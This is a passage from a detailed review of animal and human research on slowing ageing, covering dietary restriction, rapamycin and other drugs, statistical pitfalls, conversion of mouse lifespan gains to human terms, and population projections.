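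A follow-up study, *Longitudinal Fragility Phenotyping Predicts Lifespan and Age-Associated Morbidity*, enrolled mice that survived to about two and a half years. It included 26 of the 192 mice with unlimited food, 34 and 51 from the fasting groups, 56 of those on 20% less food and 79 of those on 40% less. A modest delay in death greatly changes the share still alive at an age when most mice have died, so having three times as many survivors does not mean that lives were three times as long. Among the enrolled mice, the median age at death was 34.6 months with unlimited food and 40.8 months with 40% less, a difference of 18%. This comparison leaves out the mice that died before enrollment, so 18% is not the gain for the whole group.

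Genetic differences between the mice affected lifespan more than diet did. Within each diet group, the mice that best maintained their weight under stress tended to live longest. The diets also improved metabolic measures such as fasting blood sugar, but the mice with the largest improvements did not live longer. Gary Churchill, one of the study's leaders, concluded that weight loss and better metabolic results in human trials may be poor predictors of lifespan (Benios, *Study Links Calorie Restriction to Longevity*).

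### Drugs and genes

Rapamycin, the transplant drug that Suh is testing on women's ovaries, has the best record of any drug in these experiments. In 2009 the ITP showed that it lengthened the lives of mice that first received it at 20 months, and at least twelve other research groups have since tested it, according to the review *Bench to bedside*. Another review, *Insights into the therapeutic strategies for aging and aging-associated diseases*, reports that late treatment lengthened life by 14% in females and 9% in males. The ITP's best results with rapamycin alone are about twice as large, but later experiments also varied the dose, so the difference doesn't measure how much starting late reduces the benefit.

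In *The geroprotectors trametinib and rapamycin combine additively to extend mouse healthspan*, Gkioni, Nespital and colleagues (2025) combined rapamycin with trametinib, a cancer drug that blocks a different growth signal. They gave hybrid mice one drug, both or neither from six months of age, with about 100 to 120 mice of each sex in every group. The combination increased median lifespan by 34.9% in females, the largest gain of any drug treatment described here.

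In *Inhibition of IL-11 signalling extends mammalian healthspan and lifespan*, Widjaja, Lim and colleagues (2024) targeted interleukin-11, a protein that promotes inflammation and becomes more abundant with age. They deleted its gene in some mice and gave others an antibody against it from 75 weeks of age. Deleting the gene raised median lifespan from 120.9 to 151 weeks. When they published, too few males without the gene had died to calculate a median for that group, and they say the full size of the gain is not yet known.

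*Late-life semaglutide treatment slows ageing and extends lifespan in female mice* (Feng, Barthez and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for a drug that millions of people already take for diabetes or obesity. The researchers injected 40 female mice with semaglutide every day from the age of 20 months and 39 others with salt water. Median lifespan was 834 days with the drug and 742 without. Semaglutide also cut food intake by 24%, which may explain the gain. A separate group of mice received 24% less food without the drug, but the researchers followed them for only five months, too short to compare lifespans.

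The table gives the median gains from these and other treatments. Acarbose is a diabetes drug that slows the digestion of starch, and glycine is an amino acid.

| Treatment | Males | Females | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin and trametinib | 27.4% | 34.9% | Gkioni and colleagues |
| Rapamycin and acarbose | 29% | – | Austad and colleagues |
| Rapamycin, best ITP results | 23% | 26% | Austad and colleagues |
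| Antibody against interleukin-11 | 22.5% | 25% | Widjaja and colleagues |
| Rapamycin in alternate weeks | 16.6% | 17.4% | Gkioni and colleagues |
| Acarbose | 22% | 5% | *Beyond Diabetes* |
| Semaglutide | not tested | 12.4% | Feng and colleagues |
| Trametinib | 10.2% | 7.2% | Gkioni and colleagues |
| Glycine | under 5% | under 5% | Austad and colleagues |

Some mutations lengthen life more than any drug. The Ames dwarf mutation, which disrupts the development of the pituitary gland, lengthens life by more than 40%, and other mutations that reduce growth hormone or the response to it typically add 20–40%. Much of this benefit seems to depend on events before puberty. Young Ames dwarf mice that received growth hormone for six weeks lost their lifespan advantage. A treatment that worked the same way might therefore do little for people who are already adults.

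### Sex and age at first treatment

Of the 14 drugs or combinations that have lengthened the lives of mice in the Interventions Testing Program (ITP), nine did so only in males. One of these is 17-alpha-estradiol, a form of oestrogen with weak feminising effects, which lengthens male lives even when treatment starts late in life. Canagliflozin, a diabetes drug, lengthened male lives when treatment began at 16 months but shortened female lives. Old females had about three times as much of the drug in their blood as old males, so the dose may have been toxic for them.

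Austad and colleagues regard the difference between the sexes as unexplained. Males in the ITP tend to die earlier than females even without treatment, which may be part of the explanation. Cheng, Liu and colleagues analysed 12,223 ITP mice in *Effect of sex on age-specific mortality reduction in response to anti-aging interventions* (2018) and found that male-only treatments mainly prevented deaths before the median age. Treatments that worked in both sexes were more likely to reduce deaths after 30 months. Some male-only drugs may therefore protect males from an early hazard without slowing ageing much. A treatment that lengthened only men's lives by 20% would increase population about half as much as one that did so for everyone.

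The results for late treatment matter even more for population size, because how well late treatment works affects how quickly a population would grow. When the antibody treatment began at 75 weeks, untreated females had a median of about 42 weeks left to live, while treated females had 71, or 70% more. The total gain was about the same as in mice that had lacked interleukin-11 all their lives. Austad and colleagues likewise report that rapamycin begun in middle age gave essentially the full survival benefit. A treatment that worked this way in people would resemble the earlier example of delaying every death by 20 years more than the example of stretching remaining life, so most of the population growth would come within decades.

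### Health before death

Most of the successful treatments also improved some measures of health. For rapamycin, the strongest evidence comes from dissections of mice at 22 months, when more than 80% were still alive. Ten kinds of tissue damage had become more common by that age. Rapamycin reduced nine of them, five by a statistically significant amount, in organs including the liver, heart and tendons. Acarbose and 17-alpha-estradiol slowed the loss of grip strength and balance. Mice given the antibody against interleukin-11 from 75 to 100 weeks of age became stronger over that time, while untreated mice became frailer.

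Feng and colleagues found that semaglutide improved endurance, balance and spatial memory, but they tested only ten mice per group. Iiams, Skinner and colleagues (2026) found that limiting feeding hours improved health in male and female mice but lengthened life only in males (*Time-restricted feeding extends healthspan in both sexes*).

The combination of rapamycin and trametinib reduced inflammation in several organs and delayed tumours, but neither drug improved treadmill endurance or motor coordination. Rapamycin raised blood sugar in both sexes, and females that took it did slightly worse on a memory test. Females on both drugs had more fat and less lean tissue than untreated females.

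These tests show that treated mice are often healthier than untreated mice of the same age. But the treated mice are also further from death at that age, so the tests do not show that illness takes up a smaller share of their lives. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, argues that treatments postpone the period of illness without shortening it. If a mouse is healthy for 24 months and then ill for four, it is healthy for 86% of its life. If its life becomes 20% longer and it is still ill for four months, the healthy share rises only to 88%. If the period of illness also grows by 20%, the share does not change.

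To settle the question, researchers would have to record when serious illness begins in each animal and then follow it to a natural death. Most laboratories instead kill animals that are suffering. ITP staff do so when they expect a mouse to die within 48 hours, and they count its age at that point as its lifespan. When laboratories kill animals earlier, for example when a tumour reaches a certain size, the recorded period of illness is shorter than it would naturally be.

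### Short-lived control groups

A percentage gain depends on how long the untreated mice live, which varies widely even within one strain. *On standardization of controls in lifespan studies* (2024) found median lifespans from 600 to 980 days for untreated mice of the most widely used strain, C57BL/6J. In the ITP, untreated males lived 857 days on average in Michigan but 753 in Texas, according to the Lifespan Research Institute. Extending life to 900 days would be a 5% gain in Michigan and a 20% gain in Texas. Among males, treatments have also worked best in Texas.

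Pabis, Barardo and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of short-lived controls on the interpretation of lifespan experiments*, propose a "900-day rule". They estimate that healthy, well-kept mice of the common laboratory strains have a median lifespan of 900 days, give or take 50. Under this rule, a result deserves confidence if median lifespan is close to 900 days in the untreated mice or at least 950 days in the treated mice. Otherwise, the treatment may only have offset poor health or poor living conditions. Of 30 rapamycin studies, 16 met the rule, compared with one of 20 studies of metformin, a common diabetes drug.

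The antibody against interleukin-11 does well by this standard. Median lifespan, converted to days, rose from 912 to 1,117 in males and from 820 to 1,025 in females. Semaglutide fails the standard because the untreated mice lived for only 742 days and the treated ones for 834. The 742-day figure is especially low given that every mouse in the experiment had already survived to 20 months, or about 600 days. Feng and colleagues note that it is within the range others have reported for the strain, but that range includes many short-lived groups.

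Treatments appear to work better against short-lived controls partly because of chance. If the untreated group happens to die unusually early, the treated group will probably live longer even if the treatment does nothing, because the treated group is unlikely to have equally bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Pabis and colleagues simulated it by drawing both the "treated" and the "untreated" group from untreated ITP mice. The simulated gains shrank as the untreated group's lifespan increased, at almost exactly the same rate as the real gains. Chance is therefore enough to explain the pattern in the ITP.

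Biology also seems to play a part. In an experiment with 39 inbred mouse strains, calorie restriction lengthened life most in short-lived strains and did not do so in the longest-lived ones. Among females, this pattern was stronger than chance would produce, according to a simulation that accounted for the small groups of about five mice each.

Researchers who apply the rule could miss a treatment that slows ageing in a group that dies early for other reasons. Male mice in the ITP have a median lifespan of only 800 days, so control groups in even the field's best programme often fail the standard. Pabis and colleagues also point out that many people do not live in ideal conditions, so a drug that only restores a normal lifespan could still be useful to them.

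### Failures and selective reporting

Several well-known substances that other laboratories had reported to lengthen life failed to do so in the ITP, including metformin, resveratrol (a compound found in red wine) and nicotinamide riboside (a form of vitamin B3 sold as a supplement). Earlier studies had often tested resveratrol on unhealthy or short-lived mice, and the published gains for metformin and forms of vitamin B3 were sometimes below 5%. *Astaxanthin and meclizine extend lifespan in UM-HET3 male mice* (Harrison, Strong and colleagues, 2023) reported that fisetin, dimethyl fumarate, mycophenolic acid and two other compounds also failed.

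Whether a drug fails can depend on the statistical test. The ITP's usual test, the log-rank test, works best when a drug reduces the risk of death by the same proportion at every age. *The Gehan test identifies life-extending compounds overlooked by the log-rank test* reanalyzed the same data with a test that doesn't require this pattern and found possible benefits from five more drugs, including metformin and green tea extract. These results justify new experiments more than they show that the drugs work, because testing the same data a second time raises the chance of a false positive.

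According to *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality*, about a quarter of the 62 drugs that the ITP had tested lengthened life. Austad and colleagues put the success rate of experts' suggestions below 20%. The wider literature gives a much more favorable impression. *The rodent aging interventions database (RAID)* (Peto, 2025), for example, collects the studies that report longer lifespans in rodents, so it cannot show how often the same treatments failed.

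### Inbred mice, clean cages and cancer

A result from one inbred strain may not hold for others, let alone for a genetically varied population. *Genetic regulation of fasting-induced longevity effects* notes that diets can affect lifespan very differently depending on an animal's genes. The semaglutide experiment used a single inbred strain, and Gkioni and colleagues used hybrids that were much more genetically alike than ITP mice.

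Laboratory conditions can also hide a treatment's harms. ITP mice live at a constant 25°C with unlimited food and face few of the infections they would meet outside. Calorie restriction can weaken the immune system, and doctors prescribe rapamycin to suppress it. Either treatment might shorten lives where infections are more common.

Cancer kills about 80% of ITP mice, so a drug that only delayed tumours could add a good deal to their lives. Rapamycin and trametinib both act against cancer. In the interleukin-11 experiments, Widjaja and colleagues found tumours in 22 of 36 untreated mice but in only 3 of 19 that had received the antibody. The improvements in hearts, tendons and muscles show that these treatments do more than prevent cancer, but not how much of the extra lifespan those improvements account for.

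### A typical gain

Ivimey‐Cook, Sultanova and Maklakov (2025), in *Rapamycin, Not Metformin, Mirrors Dietary Restriction‐Driven Lifespan Extension in Vertebrates*, combined 911 results from 167 papers. Of these results, 787 came from mice, 83 from rats and the rest from six other species. For each result, they calculated the natural logarithm of the ratio of treated to untreated lifespan. The average for dietary restriction was 0.172, which means lifespan increased by about 19% (e^0.172 ≈ 1.19).

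| Treatment | Average gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin | 24% | 16% to 32% |
| Dietary restriction | 19% | 14% to 24% |
| Metformin | 9% | −1% to 19% |

These averages are corrected for publication bias, which made little difference. Without the correction, the gain would be 23% for rapamycin and still 19% for dietary restriction. Selective publication therefore does not seem to have inflated the averages for these two treatments, although it could still inflate those for less studied ones.

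The evidence is stronger for dietary restriction than for rapamycin. The effect of dietary restriction held whether papers reported mean or median lifespans, and also when Ivimey‐Cook and colleagues kept only mouse studies that met the 900-day standard. The effect of rapamycin on mean lifespan was not clearly different from zero without the correction for publication bias, or in the studies that met the standard. The mean is the figure that matters for population size, but many papers report only medians, so the analysis of means uses fewer data.

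The individual results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average gain of about a fifth is a poor guide to the next experiment's result. That average comes from two treatments that researchers have tested many times because early results were good. A new drug entering the ITP will most likely not extend lifespan, and if it does, it will probably do so only in males.

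## Turning a gain in mice into a gain in humans

To use these results in a population projection, researchers have to convert a gain in mice into death rates for people. The simplest conversion applies the same percentage. If a treatment makes mice live a quarter longer, a person who would have died at 80 would live to 100, a gain of 20 years. Other conversions of the same mouse result can give a gain of nine years, or one of less than eight months. The estimate depends on how the treatment changes death rates and on whether long-lived animals respond as strongly as short-lived ones.

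### Four ways to lower death rates

In the Gompertz formula, μ(x) = a · e^(bx), a sets the level of adult death rates and b sets how steeply they rise with age. A treatment could change the curve in four ways. The prime marks the new death rate.

- Lower death rates at every age: μ′(x) = c · a · e^(bx), with c below 1.
- Postponed ageing: μ′(x) = a · e^(b(x − d)), for a delay of d years.
- Slowed ageing: μ′(x) = a · e^(b′x), with b′ smaller than b.
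- A stretched age scale: μ′(x) = (a/k) · e^(bx/k), with k above 1. Everyone's age at death grows by the factor k, so with k = 1.25 a person who would have died at 60 dies at 75.

The table applies each change, starting at birth, to the earlier example, in which 1 person in 1,000 dies at age 40 and the death rate doubles every eight years.

| Change | Deaths per 1,000 at age 40 | Deaths per 1,000 at age 80 | Median age at death |
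|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 32 | 87 |
| Death rates halved | 0.5 | 16 | 95 |
| Ageing postponed by 8 years | 0.5 | 16 | 95 |
| Ageing slowed, rate doubles every 10 years | 0.5 | 8 | 106 |
| Age scale stretched by a quarter | 0.4 | 6.4 | 109 |

Halving death rates gives the same results as postponing ageing by eight years because, on a Gompertz curve, they are the same change. Since e^(b(x − d)) equals e^(−bd) · e^(bx), a delay of d years multiplies every death rate by e^(−bd). A delay of one doubling time halves the rates, and a delay of two cuts them to a quarter. The match is not quite exact in real populations because some deaths, such as those from accidents, do not follow the curve. Halving all death rates would also halve those deaths, but postponing ageing would not change them.

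Slowed ageing's large advantage in the table depends mostly on starting early. Among people who have reached 60, halving death rates from then on would raise the median age at death by 7.5 years. Slowing ageing from 60, so that death rates double every ten years, would raise it by only about 4 years, compared with 19 when treatment starts at birth.

Past progress in human survival has mostly postponed ageing. Vaupel (2010), in *Biodemography of human ageing*, reports that death rates once seen at 70 now occur at 80, and those once seen at 80 now occur at 90. Between 1950 and 2008, the age at which women could expect ten more years of life rose by about eight years in Sweden and about 12 years in Japan. The rate at which mortality climbs with age increased somewhat during much of the 20th century and then stayed roughly constant.

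The pattern looks different over a longer period. In *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts*, McCarthy and Wang (2023) fitted Gompertz curves to people aged 50 to 100 in 19 rich countries, by year of birth. Through most of the record, death rates at 50 fell but rose more steeply with age, so the improvement shrank at older ages. Demographers call this compression, because deaths are concentrated in a narrower range of ages. Postponement was the exception until the cohorts born between about 1900 and 1950. In Sweden the Gompertz slope stayed between 0.07 and 0.10 throughout, so death rates doubled with every 7 to 10 years of age.

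The best evidence for stretching comes from worms. According to a commentary quoted in *Megaworm scientists watch 100000 worms live and die*, Stroustrup and colleagues showed that the way a nematode's risk of death changes over its life is largely independent of how long it lives.

### How often treatments slow ageing in mice

In *A Reassessment of Genes Modulating Aging in Mice*, de Magalhães, Thompson and colleagues (2018) checked 30 genetic changes that other laboratories had found to lengthen life. They took the share of mice alive at each age from the published survival data, calculated the death rate in each interval and fitted a straight line to its logarithm. If a genetic change slows ageing, this line should be less steep.

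Only two of the 30 changes made the line significantly less steep. One kept mice producing the protein Cisd2 in old age, and the other gave them an extra enzyme, hMTH1. With hMTH1, the doubling time of the death rate rose from 0.20 to 0.30 years, and median lifespan rose from 2.17 to 2.51 years. Another 11 changes made the line significantly steeper, but the mice still lived longer because their death rates started from a much lower level. The Cisd2 result is hard to interpret because females with too little of the protein also had a flatter line, yet died early.

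These results are weaker evidence against slowed ageing than they appear from the count of 2 in 30. Most groups contained a few dozen mice, and the estimated slopes often had a standard error of 10% to 30%, so the test would miss many modest changes. In 2005, de Magalhães and two co-authors used the same method on a calorie-restriction experiment with more than 200 animals and found slower ageing.

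Even in larger experiments with the same kind of mouse, the same treatment can slow ageing, in the sense of lengthening the time death rates take to double, in one experiment and not in another. *Analysis of lifespan across diversity outbred mouse studies identifies multiple longevity-associated loci* (Mullis, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, one led by David Harrison and the other by Karen Svenson, each with about 1,000 genetically diverse female mice. Both tested rapamycin and a 30% cut in food. In Harrison's experiment, the diet cut death rates in youth to about a fifth, but the rates then doubled every 156 days instead of every 193. In Svenson's, the diet did not significantly change the starting level or the doubling time, though the mice lived 18% longer. Rapamycin lengthened the doubling time from 173 to 323 days in Svenson's experiment but had no clear effect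 on it in Harrison's.

### Curves that meet at about 95

In people, too, death rates that start lower rise more steeply with age. The demographers Natalia Gavrilova and Leonid Gavrilov call this the compensation effect of mortality. In *Compensation Effect of Mortality* (2019), they fitted death rates between ages 30 and 80 in UN life tables for 241 countries and regions, using a Gompertz curve plus a constant for deaths unrelated to age. Populations with lower initial death rates had steeper curves, and the curves converged at about age 94.5. The same researchers had found convergence at age 95 in data from before the 1960s, so half a century of falling death rates had not moved the meeting point.

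If a new treatment followed this pattern, it would add much less than the table suggests. Suppose it halved the death rate at 40 but left the rate at 95 unchanged. The rate would then double every seven years instead of every eight, and the median age at death would rise by 2.4 years instead of 8.

Part of the pattern in mice may come from how researchers fit the curves. When a line is fitted to a few dozen deaths around the age of two, any error that makes it too steep also makes its level at birth too low. De Magalhães and colleagues found that slope and starting level were almost perfectly correlated across the groups in the life-extension experiments. National populations are too large for such chance errors to matter much, so the human pattern is probably real. But the point where the human lines meet lies outside the age range that Gavrilova and Gavrilov fitted, and a pattern among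 untreated populations does not limit what a drug could do. Gavrilova and Gavrilov found the same pattern in mice from the Interventions Testing Program, but some treatments there broke it by lengthening life while lowering the slope.

### One mouse result, three conversions

In Harrison's experiment, median lifespan was 891 days for mice that ate freely and 1,121 days for those given 30% less food, a gain of 230 days, or 25.8%.

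Applying the same percentage to a human life of 80 years gives a gain of 20.6 years. This assumes that the treatment stretches the whole age scale by the same factor in both species.

Another option is to apply the same proportional cut in death rates. Mullis and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 0.47, which means that on average the restricted mice died at 47% of the rate of the others. In people, a lasting cut of that size would have the same effect as postponing ageing by:

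log₂(1/0.47) × 8 years = 1.09 × 8 years = 8.7 years

The logarithm is the number of times the death rate has halved, and each halving corresponds to one human doubling time. The range of doubling times that McCarthy and Wang found in Sweden gives a result of 7.5 to 10.8 years.

The third conversion assumes that people gain the same amount of time as mice. In that case the treatment adds 230 days, or 0.6 years.

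| Conversion | Harrison's experiment | Svenson's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Same percentage | 20.6 years | 14.4 years |
| Same cut in death rates | 8.7 years | 7.5 years |
| Same number of days | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |

At 100 million births a year, the world's population would eventually be about 2 billion, 900 million or 60 million larger, depending on which figure from Harrison's experiment is used.

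Estimating the same cut in death rates from the gain in days can give a much higher figure. If the treatment delayed ageing by 230 days and the death rate of mice doubles every 0.30 years, it halved the death rate 2.1 times, which is equivalent to 17 years in people. A doubling time of 0.30 years is the median among the untreated groups in the life-extension experiments that de Magalhães and colleagues analysed, but many of those mice were inbred and the groups were small. The untreated mice in Harrison's own experiment had a doubling time of 193 days, or 0.53 years, which gives 9.6 years in people. That is close to the 8.7 years from the hazard ratio, so about nine years is the better estimate for this experiment.

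The doubling times also explain why applying the mice's percentage gain in lifespan to humans adds so much more than applying the cut in death rates. An untreated mouse in Harrison's experiment lived for 4.6 doubling times, while a person who dies at 80 has lived for ten. Halving the death rate therefore lengthens a mouse's life by a larger fraction than a person's.

Translating the cut in death rates gives similar answers for the two experiments, and it works even when a treatment starts too late to change the median. Harrison's and Svenson's teams gave some mice rapamycin from 16 months of age, and the hazard ratios were 0.77 and 0.74. In people, that would be a delay of 3.0 to 3.5 years. But the method assumes the same cut at every age. In Harrison's restricted mice, the fitted curves imply a cut of about four-fifths in youth but only about half at 1,100 days.

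### Why long-lived animals might gain less

There is an evolutionary argument for adding roughly the same number of days in mice and humans, although that sounds implausible. Many biologists think that hungry animals live longer because they evolved to survive famines. An animal that cannot raise young during a famine does better to put its energy into maintaining its body and reproduce when food returns. De Grey (2005), in *The unfortunate influence of the weather on the rate of ageing*, points out that natural selection can preserve this ability only for famines that happen often enough. The weather determines how long famines last, and mice and humans live through the same weather, so all land animals should be able to delay reproduction for about the same length of time. De Grey concludes that eating less, or taking a drug that imitates its effects, would add at most two or three years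 to human life.

De Grey's argument applies only to treatments that work through calories or the body's sensing of them, not to those that repair damage or block inflammation. Rapamycin is a borderline case. It blocks a protein that responds to nutrients, but *Bench to bedside* reports that rapamycin and calorie restriction leave very different molecular traces in mice.

Rae (2006), in *You don't need a weatherman*, replied that rodents keep gaining lifespan as their food is cut, even when they get too little to survive in the wild and hunger interferes with their reproduction. Allowing for this, Rae found that data from different species, including humans, fitted proportional gains better than equal ones. The biologist Margo Adler rejects the premise about famine, arguing in Scientific American's *Hunger Gains* that a wild animal that puts off reproduction will probably die before it reproduces,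 from a predator, an infection or the hunger itself. If Adler is right, the length of famines cannot determine how much life a restricted diet adds. That would remove de Grey's reason for a limit of two or three years, but it would not show that gains are proportional.

Shanley and Kirkwood (2006), in *Caloric restriction does not enhance longevity in all species*, are more pessimistic than de Grey. They note that some species do not live longer on less food, and that investing more in maintaining the body is not always the best response to a food shortage. On their account, eating less might not lengthen human life at all.

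John Phelan and Michael Rose estimated in 2005 that eating only 1,500 calories a day for life would lengthen human life by about five years, or 7%. They assumed a straight-line relationship between calories and lifespan and estimated its slope from Japanese men. *A pessimistic model of human CR longevity benefits* (Pomerleau, 2016) gives the daily intakes as about 5,500 calories for sumo wrestlers, 2,300 for average Japanese men and 1,900 for Okinawan men. Alzforum, a website for Alzheimer's researchers, gives their range as 3% to 7%, compared with gains of up to 60% in animals. Phelan and Rose argue that the gain is smaller in humans because rodents use much of their energy for reproduction and can save it when food is short, while humans use little.

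The estimate depends mainly on the sumo wrestlers. If eating 800 fewer calories adds five years of life, then men who eat 3,200 more calories than average should die about 20 years early. That figure measures the harm done by obesity and is little evidence of what happens when a slim person eats less. One scientist commenting on Alzforum objected that the wrestlers die of diabetes and clogged arteries, and that the rodents in these experiments did not reproduce. Another pointed out that Okinawans ate only 5% to 15% less than they needed, for about half their lives, and still outlived Americans by about 10%. This comparison has the same flaw as the model, because Okinawans and Americans differ in much more than calories.

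### Dogs and lemurs

Experiments on animals that live longer than mice are a better test than these arguments. In 2002 Richard Kealy and colleagues reported on 48 Labrador retrievers, half of which had received 25% less food than their littermates since puppyhood. Blagosklonny describes an experiment in which grey mouse lemurs, small primates from Madagascar, ate 30% less.

| Animals | Lifespan with normal food | Gain on less food |
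|---|---|---|
| Mice, Harrison's experiment | 2.4 years (median) | 0.6 years (26%) |
| Labrador retrievers | 11.2 years (median) | 1.8 years (16%) |
| Grey mouse lemurs | 11.3 years (maximum) | 2.5 years (22%) |

Dogs and lemurs gained three to four times as many days as mice, so the assumption that all species gain the same number of days looks wrong. The percentage gains are much closer, though the lemur figure depends on the oldest animal in each group, so it is sensitive to chance. These results do not refute de Grey's limit of two or three years for humans, because a gain of about a fifth in an animal that lives for 11 years is only about two years. Testing the limit would require an animal that lives much longer.

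### The two rhesus monkey experiments

Two American experiments that began in the late 1980s tested a diet with about 30% less food in rhesus monkeys, which can live for up to about 40 years. Their results conflicted. At the University of Wisconsin, Ricki Colman and colleagues reported in 2014 that monkeys on a normal diet had died at almost 1.8 times the rate of those on the restricted diet. The same ratio in people would mean a delay of 6.7 years. At the National Institute on Aging, Julie Mattison and colleagues had reported in 2012 that monkeys on the restricted diet lived no longer than the others.

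In a joint analysis published in 2017, the two teams attributed much of the disagreement to the control groups. Monkeys in the Wisconsin control group could eat as much as they wanted, and their food was about 28% sugar by weight. The NIA gave its control group fixed portions of a diet with about 4% sugar, so those monkeys were slimmer and, in effect, already on a mild restriction. The NIA also started some monkeys on the restricted diet as juveniles, and these gained no survival advantage.

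On this explanation, most of the benefit comes from avoiding overeating, and further restriction adds little. The Wisconsin result would then be relevant to people who overeat, and the NIA result to people who don't. SENS Research Foundation's *CR in Nonhuman Primates* discusses a related "dose-response" hypothesis, under which restriction might still work in humans. The foundation nonetheless doubts that drugs that imitate restriction will be effective, and urges researchers to work on repairing the damage of ageing instead.

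The monkey results do not show which conversion to use. A gain equivalent to 6.7 human years would be well above de Grey's limit, while no gain would be well below what either the percentage or the cut in death rates predicts from mice.

### Rapamycin in marmosets and dogs

Rapamycin has also been tested in primates. *Bench to bedside* reports preliminary results from 66 middle-aged marmosets, small South American monkeys, with treated animals living 15% longer. They received the drug in yogurt from Monday to Friday, according to *Constitutive Activation of Skeletal Muscle mTORC1 Drives Pro‐Inflammatory Gene Expression* (2026). *Mikhail ‘Misha’ Blagosklonny’s enduring legacy in geroscience* says that Adam Salmon presented findings from primates at a conference in 2024, but the full results had not appeared by May 2026.

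The 15% gain in marmosets is similar to what rapamycin achieves in mice when treatment starts late, but it is uncertain. If individual lifespans typically differ from the average by a quarter, two groups of 33 marmosets would differ by about 6% by chance, so the true effect could be anywhere from 3% to 27%. A 15% gain in human lifespan would be 12 years, but the hazard ratios from Harrison's and Svenson's mice suggest a gain of about three years.

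The marmosets did not become healthier in every respect. *Inhibition of mTORC1 by rapamycin results in feedback activation of AktS473* compares the joints of 24 marmosets given rapamycin with those of 41 untreated ones and concludes that the drug aggravates signs of osteoarthritis.

The TRIAD trial is giving rapamycin or a placebo once a week to middle-aged pet dogs weighing 20 to 55 kg. It had enrolled 158 dogs by 2025 and will run for three years, but has no results yet. Rapamycin suppresses the immune system, and pet dogs share their owners' homes and many of their infections, so the trial will be a harder test of the drug than studies of mice in clean laboratory cages.

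### Trials in people

No trial has shown that calorie restriction or rapamycin lengthens human life. The existing trials are too short and too small to show this, and they measure health instead.

The largest trial of calorie restriction in people of healthy or slightly raised weight is CALERIE. Its second phase assigned 143 adults to cut their calories by 25% for two years and 75 to eat as usual. The restricted group lost weight, and their blood pressure and cholesterol improved. But even with professional support, they cut their calories by only about 12% on average, half the target. This difficulty in keeping to the diet matters for population projections.

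The PEARL trial tested rapamycin in healthy older adults, who took 5 mg, 10 mg or a placebo once a week for 48 weeks. The trial was completed by 114 people, and the results were published in 2025. The drug did not reduce fat around the organs, the main outcome measured. Women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue and reported less pain. Serious side effects were no more common with rapamycin than with the placebo. The body absorbs the preparation used in the trial poorly, so the effective doses were considerably lower than the stated ones.

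Smaller trials have also had mixed results. *Bench to bedside* describes a pilot study in which 1 mg a day improved several measures of heart function in older men. The same dose did not change markers of Alzheimer's disease in people with mild cognitive impairment, probably because the drug did not reach the fluid around the brain.

Besides weakening the immune system, rapamycin can raise blood fats in people. Mice are relatively resistant to clogged arteries, so experiments on them would reveal little of the harm this could do. Heart disease kills many older people, so the drug's net benefit could be smaller in humans than in mice even if it slowed ageing equally in both.

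### What biomarkers can show

Because a full human lifespan takes too long to observe, researchers look for biomarkers, measurements that indicate how fast a person is ageing. The best known are epigenetic clocks, which estimate age from chemical marks on DNA. *Graded Calorie Restriction Causes Graded Slowing of Epigenetic Ageing in Mice* (2025) found that the less mice ate, the more slowly they aged by this measure. Earlier work had found that the same feeding regime lengthened life by 14% at 20% restriction, 31% at 30% and 48% at 40%.

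Other clocks match lifespan less well. *LivAge* (2026) estimates a mouse's age from gene activity in its liver. It gives clearly younger ages for two kinds of long-lived dwarf mice, but only marginally younger ages for another long-lived kind, mice born without the growth hormone receptor. Calorie restriction lowered the estimated age after eight months but not after two. A short trial could therefore miss the effect of a treatment that works.

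In CALERIE, one epigenetic clock indicated that restricted eaters were ageing 2% to 3% more slowly, while two others showed no significant change. If ageing 2.5% more slowly for life made life 2.5% longer, it would add two years. Mice live about 14% longer on a 20% calorie restriction, so a proportional gain from a 12% restriction would be about 8%, or nearly seven human years. The clock result suggests a smaller benefit, but nobody has shown that a change in the clock's reading predicts a change in lifespan.

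A biomarker can predict death well among untreated people and still be misleading about a treatment's effect. For example, high blood sugar is a warning sign in people, but rapamycin raises blood sugar in mice while lengthening their lives. To validate an ageing clock, researchers would have to show that treatments which change its reading more also extend life more. They can do this in mice, where at least eight drugs lengthen life by 12% or more, according to Austad and colleagues, but not in humans, because no treatment for human ageing has been proven to work.

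Counting deaths would avoid the problem, and it does not require waiting for a whole generation to die. At the death rates in the earlier Gompertz example, a five-year trial of about 5,300 people aged 70, half of them on a placebo, would have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% cut in mortality. A cut of that size, if it lasted, would postpone ageing by about three years.

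## Published projections in which ageing is slowed or stopped

Few demographers have put a treatment for ageing into a full population projection. Their results run from 2% more Americans in 2050 to nearly 50% more people in the world in 2100. Much of that spread comes from how completely ageing stops in each projection and how far into the future the projection extends.

### The United States to 2050

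The first projection of a whole country with slower ageing came from a research network on ageing societies set up by the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity. In *Aging in America in the Twenty-first Century*, Olshansky, Goldman and colleagues (2009) projected the US population from 2000 to 2050 with the Census Bureau's cohort-component software. They kept fertility at 2.1 children per woman and net migration at one million people a year, so their scenarios differ only in death rates.

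The projections hold death rates from accidents, homicides and suicides at their 2000 levels, along with all death rates before age 15. They treat all other deaths as ageing-related and change the rates of those deaths in one of two ways.

In the disease scenario, diseases are still treated one at a time, but progress is faster than before. Postponing ageing-related deaths by five years had taken 20 to 30 years in the United States. Olshansky and colleagues assumed one five-year delay by 2030 and another by 2050, so that an 85-year-old in 2050 has the same risk of death as an 80-year-old in 2030.

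In the slowed-ageing scenario, a treatment lowers the slope of the ageing-related death rates by 20% by 2050. In Gompertz terms, the rates double about every ten years of age instead of every eight. Other versions of the scenario use reductions of 10%, 30% and 40%. The range comes from mouse experiments that de Magalhães and two co-authors analysed in 2005.

Life expectancy in 2050 comes to 86.2 years in the disease scenario and 89.6 in the slowed-ageing scenario. The populations, in millions, are much closer:

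| Age in 2050 | Disease scenario | Slowed ageing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 311.2 | 310.2 | −1.0 |
| 65–84 | 72.3 | 73.0 | +0.7 |
| 85 and over | 27.0 | 34.7 | +7.7 |
| Total | 410.5 | 417.9 | +7.4 |

The number of people aged 85 and over is 29% higher with slowed ageing, but the total population is only 1.8% higher, mainly because that group makes up just 6.6% of the population in the disease scenario. A 29% increase in a group that size adds about 1.9% to the total.

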